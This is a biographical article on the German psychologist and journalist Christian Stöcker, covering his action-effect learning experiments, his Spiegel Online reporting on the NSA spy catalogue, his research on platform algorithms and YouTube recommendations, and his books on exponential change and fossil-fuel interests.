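# Christian Stöcker: psychologist, technology journalist and professor of digital communication

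## How did a cognitive psychologist become a journalist?

Christian Stöcker is a German cognitive psychologist, technology journalist and professor of digital communication at the Hamburg University of Applied Sciences (HAW Hamburg). He began his career measuring how fast people press keys in a laboratory. After his doctorate, he took a second degree, in cultural criticism, and wrote for newspapers on the side.

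Stöcker grew up in Würzburg, in northern Bavaria, and studied psychology there and in Bristol, according to *Speakers Bios & Abstracts* from the Drucker Forum, a management conference where he spoke. By early 1999 he had his German diploma and his own research project in the Würzburg group of Joachim Hoffmann, a psychologist who studies how people control their movements. The German Research Foundation, the country's main public funder of science, funded the project. Universität Würzburg's press release *Psychologen erforschen die Grundlagen des Lernens* (1999) gives the example of making morning coffee while half asleep. With repetition, a chain of actions such as reaching for the pot, turning on the tap and changing the filter needs less and less attention. Stöcker wanted to know whether people learn these chains better when each action has a clear effect they can perceive, and his first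 experiments suggested that they do.

As a doctoral student he also taught seminars on consciousness research and artificial intelligence, according to DIGITAL X's *Prof. Dr. Christian Stöcker*, a speaker page for a 2024 event. His own experiments dealt instead with a much older idea about how a wish turns into a movement.

### The ideomotor principle

According to the ideomotor principle, as Kiesel and Hoffmann (2003) state it in *Variable action effects*, an anticipation of the intended effects triggers every voluntary action. For example, someone who switches on the light in a dark room has learned from earlier presses to associate the movement with pressure on the fingertip, a click and a bright room. The association works in both directions, so pressing the switch makes the person expect light, and wanting light calls up the same expectation, which triggers the press. On a stimulus-response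 account, by contrast, the sight of the switch triggers the practised movement.

Hoffmann, Berner and colleagues (2007), in *Explorations of anticipatory behavioral control (ABC)*, trace the idea to Herbart in Germany in 1825 and Laycock in England in 1845. By the end of the nineteenth century most leading psychologists accepted it, including William James. Behaviourists then explained behaviour by observable stimuli alone, which excluded private mental events such as anticipations. Cognitive psychology later displaced behaviourism, but Hoffmann and his colleagues complain that it still treated the stimulus as the starting point.

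If a voluntary action is by definition one that aims at a goal, the person must have the goal in mind beforehand, so intended effects may not test the principle. Hoffmann accepts in *ABC* that this much is trivial. He argues that the interesting evidence has to come from effects nobody intended, such as the click in the dark room. Nobody presses a light switch to hear it click, so if expecting the click still helps produce the movement, the principle is more than a definition. This is why the Würzburg group spent so much effort on sounds that its participants did not need.

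### The tone experiments

The group's main tool was the serial reaction time task. A person watches a row of four positions on a screen, with a finger on each of four matching keys. When an asterisk appears at one position, the person presses the matching key as fast as possible, which brings up the next asterisk. In a 1987 study that many later researchers copied, Nissen and Bullemer had the asterisks repeat a fixed order of ten positions. Reaction times fell sharply. They barely fell in a comparison group with a random order, so the gain came from knowledge of the order and not from general practice. Experimenters usually measure that knowledge by changing the order after some training. The more people have learned about the old order, the more they slow down.

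Psychologists disagreed about what people learn in this task. Some thought it was the series of signals, others the series of key presses, and others both. In 1998 Michael Zießler suggested that people might instead be learning which action leads to which effect, since each key press brings up the next asterisk. Hoffmann, Albrecht Sebald and Stöcker extended this idea in 2001 by adding effects that had no bearing on the task.

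Stöcker (2002) retells the three experiments in his dissertation, *Der Einfluss von Handlungseffekten auf den Erwerb und die Ausführung von Bewegungssequenzen*. In the first, all participants worked through the Nissen and Bullemer sequence. For one group, each key sounded its own note of a C major chord, rising from left to right. A second group heard the same melody shifted by one step, so the same key sounded different notes at different points in the sequence. A third group heard nothing. The design depends on the second group, which saw the same positions, pressed the same keys in the same order and heard the same tune as the first, and lacked only a fixed link between key and note.

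After six blocks of training, each with twelve runs through the sequence, the experimenters switched to a nearly random order. Reaction times rose, and the size of the rise showed that the group whose notes depended on the keys had learned significantly more. The group that heard the shifted melody learned no better than the group that trained in silence, so hearing a repeating tune was not enough to help people learn.

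In the second experiment, the researchers kept the sequence of asterisks the same and changed only the notes, late in the session. People who were used to a fixed note for each key slowed down, but those whose notes had never depended on the keys did not slow down significantly when switched to another unreliable arrangement. In the third experiment, notes tied to the keys improved learning when they sounded 150 milliseconds before the next asterisk, but not when they sounded only 75 milliseconds before it.

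To explain all this the three authors borrowed a mechanism that Anthony Greenwald had proposed in 1970. Each press leaves an "effect image" made up of the touch of the key, the feel of the movement and, here, the note. As the sequence repeats, these images link up. Producing one note makes the person expect the next, and that expectation readies the finger that will produce it, ahead of the asterisk. The timing result fits well, since an expectation needs a moment to do its work. (It is not decisive. Any account on which people use one note to prepare for the next signal would also need those extra milliseconds.)

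Some positions in the sequence occur more often than others, and it ends in a straight run from right to left, so it is hard to tell which regularity people pick up. In *The influence of response–effect compatibility in a serial reaction time task*, Stöcker, Sebald and Hoffmann (2003) therefore repeated the first experiment with sequences of twelve steps in which each position follows every other exactly once. The current position then shows only that the next will be different, so a person has to use the last two positions to predict it.

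The experiment again had three groups, with 58 participants in total. Over the training blocks, responses averaged 364 milliseconds with key-bound notes, 395 in silence and 428 with the shifted melody, but only the difference between the key-bound and shifted-melody groups was statistically significant. The slowdown when the sequence changed is the better measure of learning. It was 75 milliseconds with key-bound notes, significantly more than the 49 milliseconds in each of the other two groups.

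In a second experiment, with 75 people and letters in place of asterisks, Stöcker and colleagues varied which key sounded which note. Every key now had a fixed note, but only the arrangement that rose from left to right, as on a piano, gave an advantage. Reversed or jumbled arrangements did no better than silence. So to help, an effect has to fit the action as well as follow it reliably. The statistical evidence is weaker here, though. The overall test for differences in learning between the groups just missed significance, and the advantage over the silent group was significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction.

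Participants who slowed down more when the sequence changed also tended to recall more of it afterwards. The paper supports critics who saw no convincing evidence for a popular interpretation of such experiments, that people learn the order without knowing it.

Stöcker also studied the fit between actions and events in a shorter collaboration with Wilfried Kunde, another Würzburg researcher. In 2002 they published work on signals and responses that overlap in duration. Kiesel and Hoffmann cite it as an example of compatibility, in which people typically react faster and make fewer errors when a signal and the required response share a feature. Kunde had already shown in 2001 that the same holds for responses and their effects. People begin a forceful key press sooner if a loud tone will follow it than if a quiet one will. Because the tone comes after the press, it can speed up the start only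 if the person already expects it, which makes this some of the most direct evidence for the ideomotor principle.

### What the dissertation argued

The German title means "The influence of action effects on the acquisition and execution of movement sequences". Stöcker opens by claiming that people learn movements to reach goals. He remarks that this sounds trivial but looked exotic in experimental psychology, where most studies of movement sequences dealt with muscle tensions and joint angles and left out the movements' purpose.

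Six experiments follow, the first two from the 2003 paper. In the other four, people deliberately practised short series of key presses instead of picking up a hidden order by accident. Psychologists had known since 1960 that a longer series takes longer to start, presumably because people prepare it before they begin. When each key had its own tone, this difference disappeared in the third and fourth experiments and shrank with practice in the fifth. Stöcker argued that tones help people bind single presses into larger units, or chunks, which they can then recall as a whole. In the fourth experiment, participants had to produce given tones instead of responding to signals on the screen. They made many more errors during training than the comparison group but were still somewhat quicker from the start of the test.

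Stöcker also tested whether the tones simply told people if they had pressed the right key. He trained an additional group with tones and removed them when the test began. These people took longer to start a series but were no slower once they had started, as they should have been if the tones had served only as a check on errors. When he removed the tones later, after more practice, performance did not drop significantly. He concluded that by then people had a stable expectation and no longer needed the sound.

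The sixth experiment narrows the result. Each key press made a digit appear on the screen, and the digits brought no significant benefit. Stöcker pointed to a slight trend in their favour and suggested that tones might be special because people are used to hearing them as melodies, because sounds stay in memory longer than images, and because a tone is hard to ignore. These explanations are sensible, but he called them speculation. He had shown that tones help people chain actions together, but whether other effects do so remained open.

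In *The ideomotor principle and motor sequence acquisition*, Stöcker and Hoffmann (2004) discussed the work on chunks alongside experiments by Hazeltine. Hazeltine's participants first pressed a pressure-sensitive device with varying force, then switched to pressing different keys with different fingers. They carried over more of what they had learned if the new movements produced the same series of tones as before.

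### Anticipatory behavioral control

Hoffmann had been building a general theory, anticipatory behavioral control, from such findings since 1993. Hoffmann and colleagues credit the theory to his publications of 1993 and 2003 and to a 2004 paper he wrote with Stöcker and Kunde. They do not divide up the credit, and Stöcker's share is hard to isolate, though his experiments supplied part of the evidence.

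The theory adds to the old principle an account of how the links form and a role for context. Before acting, a person anticipates an effect, and afterwards compares it with what happened. The link between action and effect grows stronger if the two match well enough and weakens if they don't, which eliminates links to accidental effects. People must also learn when an action has which effect, since braking, for example, works differently on dry and slippery roads. Once they have learned this, the situation alone can prompt the action. Hoffmann gives the example of a bus driver who pulls in at a bus stop while driving home in his private car.

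Kiesel and Hoffmann tested the claim about context with sixteen students, who pressed keys to shoot a ball into a goal. The same key press sent the ball off fast or slowly, depending on where the goals stood. Students took 386 milliseconds to respond when they could expect a fast ball and 394 when they could expect a slow one. The difference was tiny but significant, and it appeared before the ball had moved.

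Kiesel and Hoffmann list Stöcker's studies of 2001 and 2003 among the evidence that people link actions to their effects whether or not they intend those effects. Berner and Hoffmann (2009) cite the tone experiments for a more modest point, that a series of effects is one of several forms that knowledge of a sequence can take. They had reason to be cautious, because in their own earlier experiment people practised a separate sequence with each hand more than 640 times, and neither hand could then use what the other had learned. Some knowledge of a highly practised sequence is evidently specific to the hand that learned it. These researchers all worked at Würzburg, so they were partly assessing their own laboratory's results. Outside Würzburg, Rüsseler, Münte and Wiswede, in *On the influence of informational content and key-response effect mapping*, recorded brain potentials to study how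 effects that carry more or less useful information influence sequence learning.

### From Würzburg to Munich

Stöcker was already leaving research when the 2004 papers appeared. He completed his doctorate in 2003 and then took a degree in cultural criticism in Munich. Drucker Forum reports that while studying for the second degree he freelanced for the weekly Die Zeit, the daily Süddeutsche Zeitung and Spiegel Online, the news website of the magazine Der Spiegel. Spiegel Online gave him a staff job in 2005.

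## What did he do at Spiegel Online and at HAW Hamburg?

Stöcker started at Spiegel Online in February 2005 as a writer and editor for the science desk and Netzwelt, which Drucker Forum calls the site's "web, tech and media desk". He took over Netzwelt in 2011 and ran it until he left for HAW Hamburg in 2016. He also wrote several books in those years.

### The NSA catalogue

Under Stöcker, Netzwelt covered state surveillance, among other subjects. In *Shopping for Spy Gear*, published at the end of December 2013, the American computer security researcher Jacob Appelbaum, the journalist Judith Horchert and Stöcker (2013) described a 50-page internal catalogue from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts foreign communications. The article accompanied a longer feature on the NSA's hacking department, Tailored Access Operations. The technology blog Boing Boing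 (2013) reported on the article the same day.

A division called ANT supplied the hackers with special tools when their usual methods were not enough, and other NSA employees could order from its catalogue. A rigged monitor cable that let the agency see what was on a target's screen cost $30. A device that imitated a mobile phone tower, so that nearby phones would connect to it, cost $40,000. Bugs disguised as USB plugs came in packs of 50 for more than $1 million.

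Much of the article is about how such tools stay in place. One program, FEEDTROUGH, infected firewalls from the American company Juniper, which are meant to keep intruders out, and let other NSA software through to the computers behind them. It survived restarts and software upgrades. Other programs sat in the BIOS, the software that loads first when a computer starts. Because they were not on the hard drive, erasing it and installing a new operating system would not remove them, and they could then load new spyware onto the apparently clean machine. The NSA could install many of the tools over the internet, but for others its agents had to get hold of the device itself.

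Appelbaum and colleagues wrote that ANT had got into nearly all the security equipment of the industry's major companies, including Cisco and Huawei. They based this claim on ANT's own catalogue, which is good evidence that the tools existed but weak evidence of how often the agency used them or against whom. ANT did write in the entry for FEEDTROUGH that it "has been deployed on many target platforms". Many of the software items dated from 2008, and some of the servers they were meant for were no longer on sale. The reporters disclosed the material's age and said there was no sign that the manufacturers had helped or known. When asked, Cisco denied building back doors for any government, and Western Digital, Juniper and Huawei said they knew of no such modifications. Dell said only that it obeyed the law wherever it operated. The reporters did not explain in the article how Der Spiegel came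 to see the document.

A year later Stöcker and seven others, including the filmmaker Laura Poitras, wrote a second report in Der Spiegel, *Prying eyes* (2014), about the NSA's efforts against internet security. The bylines show that he worked on both stories, but not which parts were his.

### A newsroom at the university

Stöcker became professor of digital communication at HAW Hamburg in the winter semester of 2016/17, according to *Digital Communication*, the university's web page for the master's programme he heads. Some undated biographies still list him as head of Netzwelt. The master's programme began in the summer semester of 2017 with 24 students and its own newsroom. According to the university's magazine, *Impetus 25* (2017), the programme is based on the idea that practical projects teach digital communication better than textbooks and lectures do.

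The model comes from American journalism schools, which compare their newsrooms to teaching hospitals, where students learn by doing the work and the public gets the results. Students in Hamburg produce FINK.HAMBURG, an online magazine about the city and the university. Alongside their newsroom work, they take two modules in the first year, one on computing, media psychology and media management, and the other on media ethics, media law and communication planning. They do two supervised projects in the third semester. In the fourth, each student carries out a project with a media business and writes a thesis about it.

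Students also learn to build an audience using data, search engines and social media. This is slightly at odds with Stöcker's research, much of which is about the problems that arise when clicks and shares determine what people see. But journalists who ignore clicks and shares will struggle to find readers, so a practical course needs to cover them.

HAW Hamburg dissolved his department, Information and Media Communication, and the faculty above it in October 2025, according to the university's repository entry for his column *Machtkampf der KI* (2023). The entry names no successor. Stöcker has also been a fellow at THE NEW INSTITUTE, a research centre in Hamburg, where he took part in a programme on "The Human Condition in the 21st Century". The centre's profile of him, *Christian Stöcker*, gives his current research interest as information and disinformation, and how technology and the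 public sphere interact.

### Who decides what is relevant?

Soon after his move, Stöcker examined what happens when software, rather than an editor, decides which stories matter most. *Digitale Öffentlichkeit* (2017), which he wrote with Konrad Lischka, reviews the research on how search engines and social networks shape public debate. Lischka was a former deputy head of Netzwelt and by then worked for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, the foundation that commissioned the study.

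They open with a quarrel from the spring of 2017. William Shatner, who played Captain Kirk in Star Trek, promoted the organisation Autism Speaks to his 2.5 million Twitter followers. Many autistic people object to Autism Speaks, which had long maintained, against the scientific evidence, that vaccines cause autism. David Gorski, a cancer doctor who writes against medical misinformation, politely explained the controversy in a series of tweets. Shatner searched for Gorski's name online and shared what he found without checking it. One article, from a site run by an anti-vaccine conspiracy theorist, called Gorski a paid liar for the vaccine industry. Shatner did not share the conspiracy theorist's views, but he was in a hurry, the search engine had shown him the article and he had a huge audience, which was enough to spread the smear.

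Lischka and Stöcker argue that the main limit on public debate has shifted from access to publishing, which editors controlled, to people's attention. Anyone can now publish, but the software of companies such as Google and Facebook distributes much of that attention. The software estimates what is relevant from how long users look at a page, how fast they scroll, and what they click, like, share or comment on. But users can react only to what the software has already selected for them. In *The digital public*, the English summary of the study, Lischka and Stöcker (2017) therefore doubt that anyone can sort the process into a simple chain of causes and effects.

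The psychologist's contribution is clearest in the explanation of how users react to content. Platforms make reacting as easy as possible, so people often do it without much thought. They forward articles they cannot have read and share things to show which political camp they belong to. They comment on and forward emotional content particularly often, above all when the emotions are negative. A misleading headline that many people forward becomes easy to remember, and people tend to assume that what they easily remember is common or likely, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. This happens even if the article corrects the headline's exaggeration, since few people read that far.

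Engineers can also misread users' reactions. Facebook used to treat hiding a post as a sign of displeasure. In 2015 it turned out that 5 percent of users accounted for 85 percent of all hidden posts. These "super hiders" were content and were just clearing away what they had read, so Facebook changed its calculation. People also use bots, programs that pose as human users, to distort the figures. Lischka and Stöcker cite an estimate that 400,000 bots produced about a fifth of the Twitter discussion of the 2016 presidential debates in the United States. They add that nobody knows how much bots change votes, but bots' clicks and shares still count towards relevance.

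All this makes a strong case that quick reactions are a poor measure of what a democracy needs to know. The case that platforms polarise society is weaker, and Lischka and Stöcker present it more cautiously. The early evidence came mostly from the United States, where the first-past-the-post electoral system may itself encourage polarisation. Lischka and Stöcker thought that echo chambers, in which people hear only opinions like their own, could form at least among people with extreme views. In August 2018 Science Media Center Germany, which provides journalists with expert comment, consulted Stöcker on a finding that breaking open the echo chamber on Twitter can increase polarisation.

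More recent work supports the point about emotion. In *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions*, Habib and Nithyanand (2025) created artificial YouTube accounts and had each choose videos according to an assigned emotional preference. They found that the recommendations reinforced preferences for negative emotions.

In Germany, 57 percent of internet users got some political or social information through search engines or social networks, but only 6 percent called social networks their most important news source. The English versions of the study differ on how much these platforms influenced public opinion. According to the 2017 summary, they had "neither a large nor defining influence" compared with media such as television. In the description of the full English edition, *The Digital Public* (2018), this became "a large but not a defining influence". The later wording fits the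 rest of the argument better, because the study discusses the platforms' effects at length, which would be odd if their influence were small.

Lischka and Stöcker wanted above all to let outside researchers examine the platforms, because only the companies had the data to show, for example, whether a system favoured one political side. They also proposed more variety among sorting systems, professional ethics for the people who build them, and better public information, since studies had found that many users did not know that software sorted their feeds. Their most unusual proposal was to fund research into interfaces that reward slow and careful reading, to counterbalance the work that goes into encouraging quick clicks. In a later book chapter, *Wie algorithmische Prozesse Öffentlichkeit strukturieren*, Stöcker and Lischka again describe the sorting systems as new gatekeepers whose criteria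 differ from those of journalists.

### How errors spread on YouTube

As a reporter in 2015, Stöcker wrote an article for Netzwelt with his colleague Markus Böhm about advertisements that ran before hate videos against refugees on YouTube. He cited it in *Riding the wave of misclassification* (2020), a peer-reviewed conference paper he wrote with the computer scientist Mike Preuss. They asked why YouTube's automatic suggestions sometimes drift from harmless videos to extreme or disturbing ones.

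Stöcker and Preuss were interested in "contextually inappropriate" videos, which reach the wrong audience but are not necessarily bad in themselves. In 2017, for instance, journalists reported that YouTube was leading small children from the cartoon Peppa Pig to violent parodies of it. An adult might find such a parody funny, so moderators who check one video at a time have no reason to remove it. The harm may occur in a few scattered viewing sessions that nobody else sees.

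Stöcker and Preuss examined some critics' claim that YouTube's recommender system, the software that chooses what a user sees next, favoured extreme material by design. They checked it against a technical description that Covington, Adams and Sargin had published in 2016. The system first picks several hundred candidate videos and then ranks them for the individual user. To pick the candidates, it treats every video as a point in a space with many dimensions, where similar videos are close together, and looks for the nearest neighbours of what the user has just watched. If many people watch two videos in succession, the system moves them closer together. Stöcker and Preuss found nothing in this that would push people towards extremes. They suspected that the system misjudges some videos and that curious users then make the mistake worse.

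They built a simple simulation of the first stage to test the idea. Each video has two positions in a space of 256 dimensions. The "real" position is where a perfect system would place it. The "apparent" position adds an error of about 10 percent, and the simulated system has access only to this one. Whenever a simulated user watches two videos in a row, a weak force pulls their apparent positions together.

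Suppose the system has placed a violent parody too close to the original cartoon because the two share characters and keywords. It suggests the parody to children who have just watched the cartoon, and some of them watch it, perhaps out of curiosity or shock. The system records only that children watched both videos, so it moves the two closer and suggests the parody to more children.

Stöcker and Preuss concluded that autoplay, which starts the top suggestion unless the user steps in, is especially problematic. With autoplay, a wrong suggestion can count as a view even though nobody chose it. They also concluded that preventing wrong suggestions completely is very hard, and perhaps impossible, because a recommender has to learn from what users do. YouTube could slow the spread of errors by updating the system less often, but that would also slow the spread of the popular hits that the company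 and its users want.

In the simulation, small errors and ordinary curiosity were enough to produce drift, but this doesn't establish whether or how often the same thing happened on YouTube. Stöcker and Preuss had no viewing data from the company, so they assumed the 10 percent error and argued that a different figure would only change the speed of the drift. They also left out the personal ranking in the second stage and acknowledged that YouTube had probably changed many details since 2016.

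According to Popular Science's *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*, researchers from five universities found that YouTube's recommendations do not necessarily lead people down "rabbit holes" of ever more radical videos, and suggested that this might be due to changes the company made in 2019. If so, Stöcker and Preuss were modelling a system that YouTube had already altered when their paper came out in July 2020. A more basic difficulty is that measuring a recommender's effect requires knowing what the same person would have watched without it. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* that earlier attempts lacked a suitable comparison of this kind.

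The concern about autoplay has held up somewhat better. In *Is YouTube Still a Radicalizer?*, Markmann and Grimme navigated YouTube with a remotely controlled browser, with and without autoplay, using personal accounts and anonymously. They found that the platform still relied on familiar methods of holding people's attention. Researchers at Penn State found signs that people more easily notice they are heading into extreme content if they can control autoplay themselves.

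### Sorting reader comments

Stöcker also worked on Forum 4.0, a project that brought together computer scientists and media researchers in Hamburg from 2018 to 2020. According to the project page, Universität Hamburg's *Semi-automated analysis, aggregation, and visualization of user comments*, they wanted to find the constructive contributions in online comment sections, which have a reputation for hate speech and poor quality. At the project's first colloquium, in October 2018, Stöcker and Philipp Kessling spoke about the timing of automated retweets.

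Haering, Andersen and colleagues (2021) presented the result, an open-source program called *Forum 4.0*, at a computational linguistics conference. Stöcker is one of the paper's ten authors. A journalist with thousands of comments to read might want to find people to interview, errors in an article, or all the criticism of the government's coronavirus measures. Standard filters are not made for such specific searches. With Forum 4.0, the journalist invents a label and marks some comments that fit it and some that don't, and the program then labels the rest.

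The program uses a language model to turn each comment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Logistic regression, a much simpler statistical model, then learns from the journalist's examples which numbers go with the label and gives every other comment a probability. The journalist can ask to see the comments with a probability near 50 percent first. Those predictions are the least certain, so the journalist's decisions on them improve the model the most. The program retrains the model after enough new decisions. This is fast because the model is simple. Training on 500 examples took about a tenth of a second with the better of the two language models the team tried.

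For the main test, the researchers used 9,336 German comments from the Austrian newspaper Der Standard. Forum moderators had already marked 1,625 of them as personal stories. The team first gave the program ten of the moderators' decisions to learn from, then added ten more at a time. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of personal stories the program recognised and the share of other comments it correctly left out. Guessing would score 0.5. The program reached 0.86 after 100 examples and 0.91 after 500. It scored 0.92 after 500 examples when identifying bug reports in English app reviews.

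These figures are encouraging, because a newsroom could label a hundred examples in an afternoon. But no journalist took part in the test. The researchers simulated one using decisions people had made earlier, and they tried only one label for each kind of text. A personal story is also fairly easy to recognise. Criticism of a policy can be harder, because it may be ironic or depend on the comment above it, and two editors may disagree about whether it counts. The researchers did not test how well the program would handle labels like that.

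## What do his books argue?

Stöcker's first three books came out of the subjects he covered at Spiegel Online. The first, published in 2007, was about Second Life, an online world where people met, built things and traded through avatars. In 2012 he and two colleagues from the site published a book on Anonymous, a loose movement of internet activists.

*Nerd Attack!* (2011), published between the two, is a history of the digital world from the Commodore 64 to Twitter and Facebook, with a focus on Germany. The Commodore 64 was the first home computer to reach millions of households. Stöcker, who grew up with computers, starts in the children's bedrooms of the 1980s, where young hackers and hobbyists helped advance the technology. He describes how they saw themselves, which films and fantastic literature influenced them, and how digital technology then changed business and society.

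He also covers the quarrels across Germany's "digital divide", between people who are at home in this world and people who are not, and urges readers to use what the technology offers. The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, a conservative daily, called the book worth reading because it showed what is at stake when digital incompetence sets the tone, a line the publisher chose for its advertising. On this reading, much of Germany's wariness of the internet comes from influential people who have little experience of it.

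### Why people misjudge doubling

Nine years later Stöcker returned to the psychology of his early career. In *Das Experiment sind wir* ("We are the experiment"), Stöcker (2020) argues that people cannot intuitively grasp exponential growth, although it now shapes most of what happens to them. THE NEW INSTITUTE dates the book to 2019, but the imprint of the original Blessing edition gives 2020, and he signed the foreword that June. The Federal Agency for Civic Education issued a special edition of *Das Experiment sind wir* (2021), and the paperback was retitled *Die Große Beschleunigung* (2022), or "The Great Acceleration". Earth-system researchers use that phrase for the steep rise of dozens of social and environmental indicators since about 1950.

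He opens with a puzzle about two people who each take 30 steps. The first takes ordinary one-metre steps and ends up 30 metres away. The second starts with a one-metre step and doubles the length each time, to two metres, then four, then eight. How far does the second person get?

The total is 2³⁰ − 1 metres, or about 1.07 million kilometres. That is nearly 27 times round the Earth, which Stöcker rounds up to almost 30. The walker has covered about one kilometre after ten steps and about 1,050 after twenty, and has still not been round the Earth once after 25. The last step alone is longer than all the others put together, so anyone who judges the walk by its first two-thirds will badly underestimate its length.

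Growth is exponential when a quantity increases by the same percentage in each period, even if it doesn't double each time. Two percent of 2.5 billion people is 50 million, but 2 percent of 5 billion is 100 million, and anything that grows by 2 percent a year doubles in about 35 years. Stöcker points out that by this definition the world's population no longer grows exponentially, because its growth rate has halved since the early 1960s. In his forewords he uses the word more loosely, equating "exponential" with "faster and faster". A falling stone also moves faster and faster, but the distance it falls does not grow exponentially, and over a long period the two kinds of curve lead to very different forecasts.

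Stöcker gives several reasons why people don't notice such growth while they live through it. The changes are fast by historical standards but too slow to see from day to day. People get used to new things so quickly that smartphones soon seem to have been around for ever. Most also idealise the past, which makes it harder to deal constructively with change.

Hindsight bias then keeps people from noticing the mistake. In studies where people predict an election result and try to recall their predictions months later, they remember figures closer to the actual result than the ones they gave. People have little reason to prepare for future surprises if they believe they saw the last one coming.

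His best real-world example is the spring of 2020, when governments at first failed to respond to the spread of Covid-19 even though they had epidemiologists to advise them. Even this example doesn't clearly test his theory, because a government can understand how fast a virus is spreading and still be reluctant to close schools.

The title comes from the same line of thought. In a proper experiment, Stöcker explains, the researcher changes one thing and holds everything else constant. To test whether pounding makes a schnitzel more tender, a cook has to pound one, leave another unpounded and otherwise prepare both the same way. But humanity is changing many things at once and has no second planet for comparison. He lists seven forces: population growth, global warming, digital hardware, machine learning, biotechnology, the extinction of species and economic growth.

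### Computing, Go and the climate

In *Das Experiment sind wir*, Stöcker starts his discussion of computing with Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then research director of the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components on a chip of a given price was doubling about every year. He expected this to last at least ten years. The doubling continued for more than fifty, though closer to once every two years. Over fifty years, that rate multiplies the starting number by about 33 million.

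Stöcker thought Moore's law was nearing its end, but he warned against judging a technology by its current state. In 2004 Der Spiegel reported that the Pentagon's self-driving vehicles were so slow that joggers could overtake them. Fourteen years later Google's sister company Waymo got permission to run cars in California without a human driver as backup. He concluded that the stage at which a technology is "not good enough" passes very quickly by the standards of human history, although fourteen years is a long time for someone planning a career or a law.

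Stöcker expected machine learning to replace Moore's law as the source of acceleration, and he uses the board game Go to explain machine learning. A chess player has about 35 possible moves on average and a Go player about 250. Looking three moves ahead means considering 42,875 positions in chess and more than 15 million in Go, too many for the methods that had worked for chess. DeepMind, a British company owned by Google, trained neural networks on human games and on games its program AlphaGo played against itself. One network selected promising moves and another evaluated positions, so the program had to examine far fewer positions.

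Stöcker considers it a typical error to predict the future of a learning machine from what it can do today. He sees this error in how Go players judged DeepMind's program AlphaGo. In January 2016 DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, in all five games. Go players were not very impressed, because the best professionals were far stronger than Fan. On a German-language Go site, more than 70 percent of about 400 voters expected Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, to beat the program that March, but he lost four games to one.

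The story is good evidence for that claim about forecasting, but weaker evidence that AI was improving exponentially. A single match is only one point on a curve, and a sudden jump would have surprised the voters just as much as steady doubling. Still, the warning has remained relevant. In the preface to *Die Große Beschleunigung*, dated February 2023, Stöcker could recommend his Go chapter, almost unchanged, as an introduction to ChatGPT.

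In 2020, Stöcker wrote that carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions were still rising exponentially, and that the curve bent upwards even on a logarithmic scale. Steady percentage growth appears as a straight line on such a scale, so an upward bend would mean that the growth rate itself was increasing. That is a much stronger claim than his argument needs, and in his 2024 book he says only that emissions keep rising. He adds that temperature rises in a roughly straight line, because each extra tonne of CO2 traps a little less heat than the one before. He warns that even a steady rise can make whole regions uninhabitable.

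The last chapter is titled "Only the exponential function can save us". Wind and solar power, storage and electric cars can also grow exponentially, and Stöcker saw this happening in China in 2020. In 2023 he expected new legislation to bring the same growth to the United States.

Burkhard Vollmers (2021), reviewing *Das Experiment sind wir* for a journal of vocational education, called the book excellent and praised its style and range. He read it as a modern anthropology, an account of how people relate to nature and to computers. He objected to Stöcker's idea that schools should look further ahead, for example by teaching science fiction in German lessons instead of the classic coming-of-age novels. Vollmers doubts that anyone can foresee which technology will matter in twenty years, because hardly anyone before 2000 predicted smartphones or social networks. He would rather have pupils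 read Edward Snowden's autobiography.

Vollmers also argues that facts about exponential curves do not move people to act. He says pupils become engaged when something in their own lives disturbs them, and that the book does not discuss how people experience change from the inside. Stöcker partly answers the first objection in the 2023 preface, writing that everyone will have to get used to constant surprise. Readers can prepare for faster change without knowing what form it will take. The objection about motivation is harder to answer with a book of explanations. The transport writer Katja Diehl (2024) said in *SheDrivesMobility 44*, an episode of her podcast, that his book had pushed her to her limits but helped her to make sense of exponential growth.

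### Who profits from fossil fuels?

In 2020, Stöcker looked largely to human psychology to explain why emissions still rise even though clean technology can grow so fast. In *Männer, die die Welt verbrennen* ("Men who are burning the world"), Stöcker (2024) puts most of the blame on people who make money from delay.

Stöcker sorts companies by how much they depend on greenhouse gases. Producers of oil, gas and coal are in the hardest position, because they would have nothing to sell if they stopped extracting them. Makers of cars, boilers and power stations can switch to products that don't burn fuel. Steel, cement and haulage firms could also switch to clean methods, but for now it would cost them more. Almost all other companies, including ice cream parlours, depend on these suppliers. Only a handful of firms are carbon-neutral or better, and many of those rely on doubtful offsets. He thinks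 manufacturers and heavy industry could change the most, at the expense of the fuel producers.

The five largest listed oil companies made a combined profit of $200 billion in 2022, and states, most of them autocracies, earned far more. Stöcker relies on the economist Aviel Verbruggen, who calculated from World Bank data that oil and gas brought in over $51 trillion between 1970 and 2020, adjusted for inflation, or close to $3 billion a day. Stöcker calls this profit, but Verbruggen's title uses the word "rents", the economists' term for what a resource earns beyond the cost of producing it. Rents include the share that governments take, so the figure is not comparable with a company's profit, though it does show how much money depends on continued extraction.

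He handles subsidies less carefully. The International Monetary Fund put fossil fuel subsidies at $7 trillion in 2022, and Stöcker presents this as evidence that the industry receives vast amounts of taxpayers' money. But as he himself reports, 82 percent of the total is "implicit". This is mainly damage from air pollution and warming that the price of fuel does not cover, along with consumption taxes that governments do not collect. The explicit subsidies were still very large, at $1.26 trillion.

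The unpaid damage is central to his economic argument, and he illustrates it with a treasure hunt. Someone digs up a chest of gold in the town park, pays the workers and the tax on the profit, and leaves everyone else to deal with the felled trees and a huge hole. Economists call such costs externalities and count them as a market failure. The German energy company RWE said it earned 3 cents on each kilowatt-hour of electricity from lignite in 2018. The Federal Environment Agency estimated that each kilowatt-hour caused 19 cents' worth of damage to health and the environment.

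### How does delay work?

Stöcker warns at the start that parts of the book will sound like a conspiracy theory. He describes a network of real conspiracies with common interests, but denies that a secret inner circle runs the world. In *Einlullen, verschleiern, Zweifel säen* (2024), an article based on the book for the political monthly Blätter, he writes only of a network with common interests and goals, not of conspiracies. This milder claim is easier to defend, because companies with the same interest often behave alike without any agreement.

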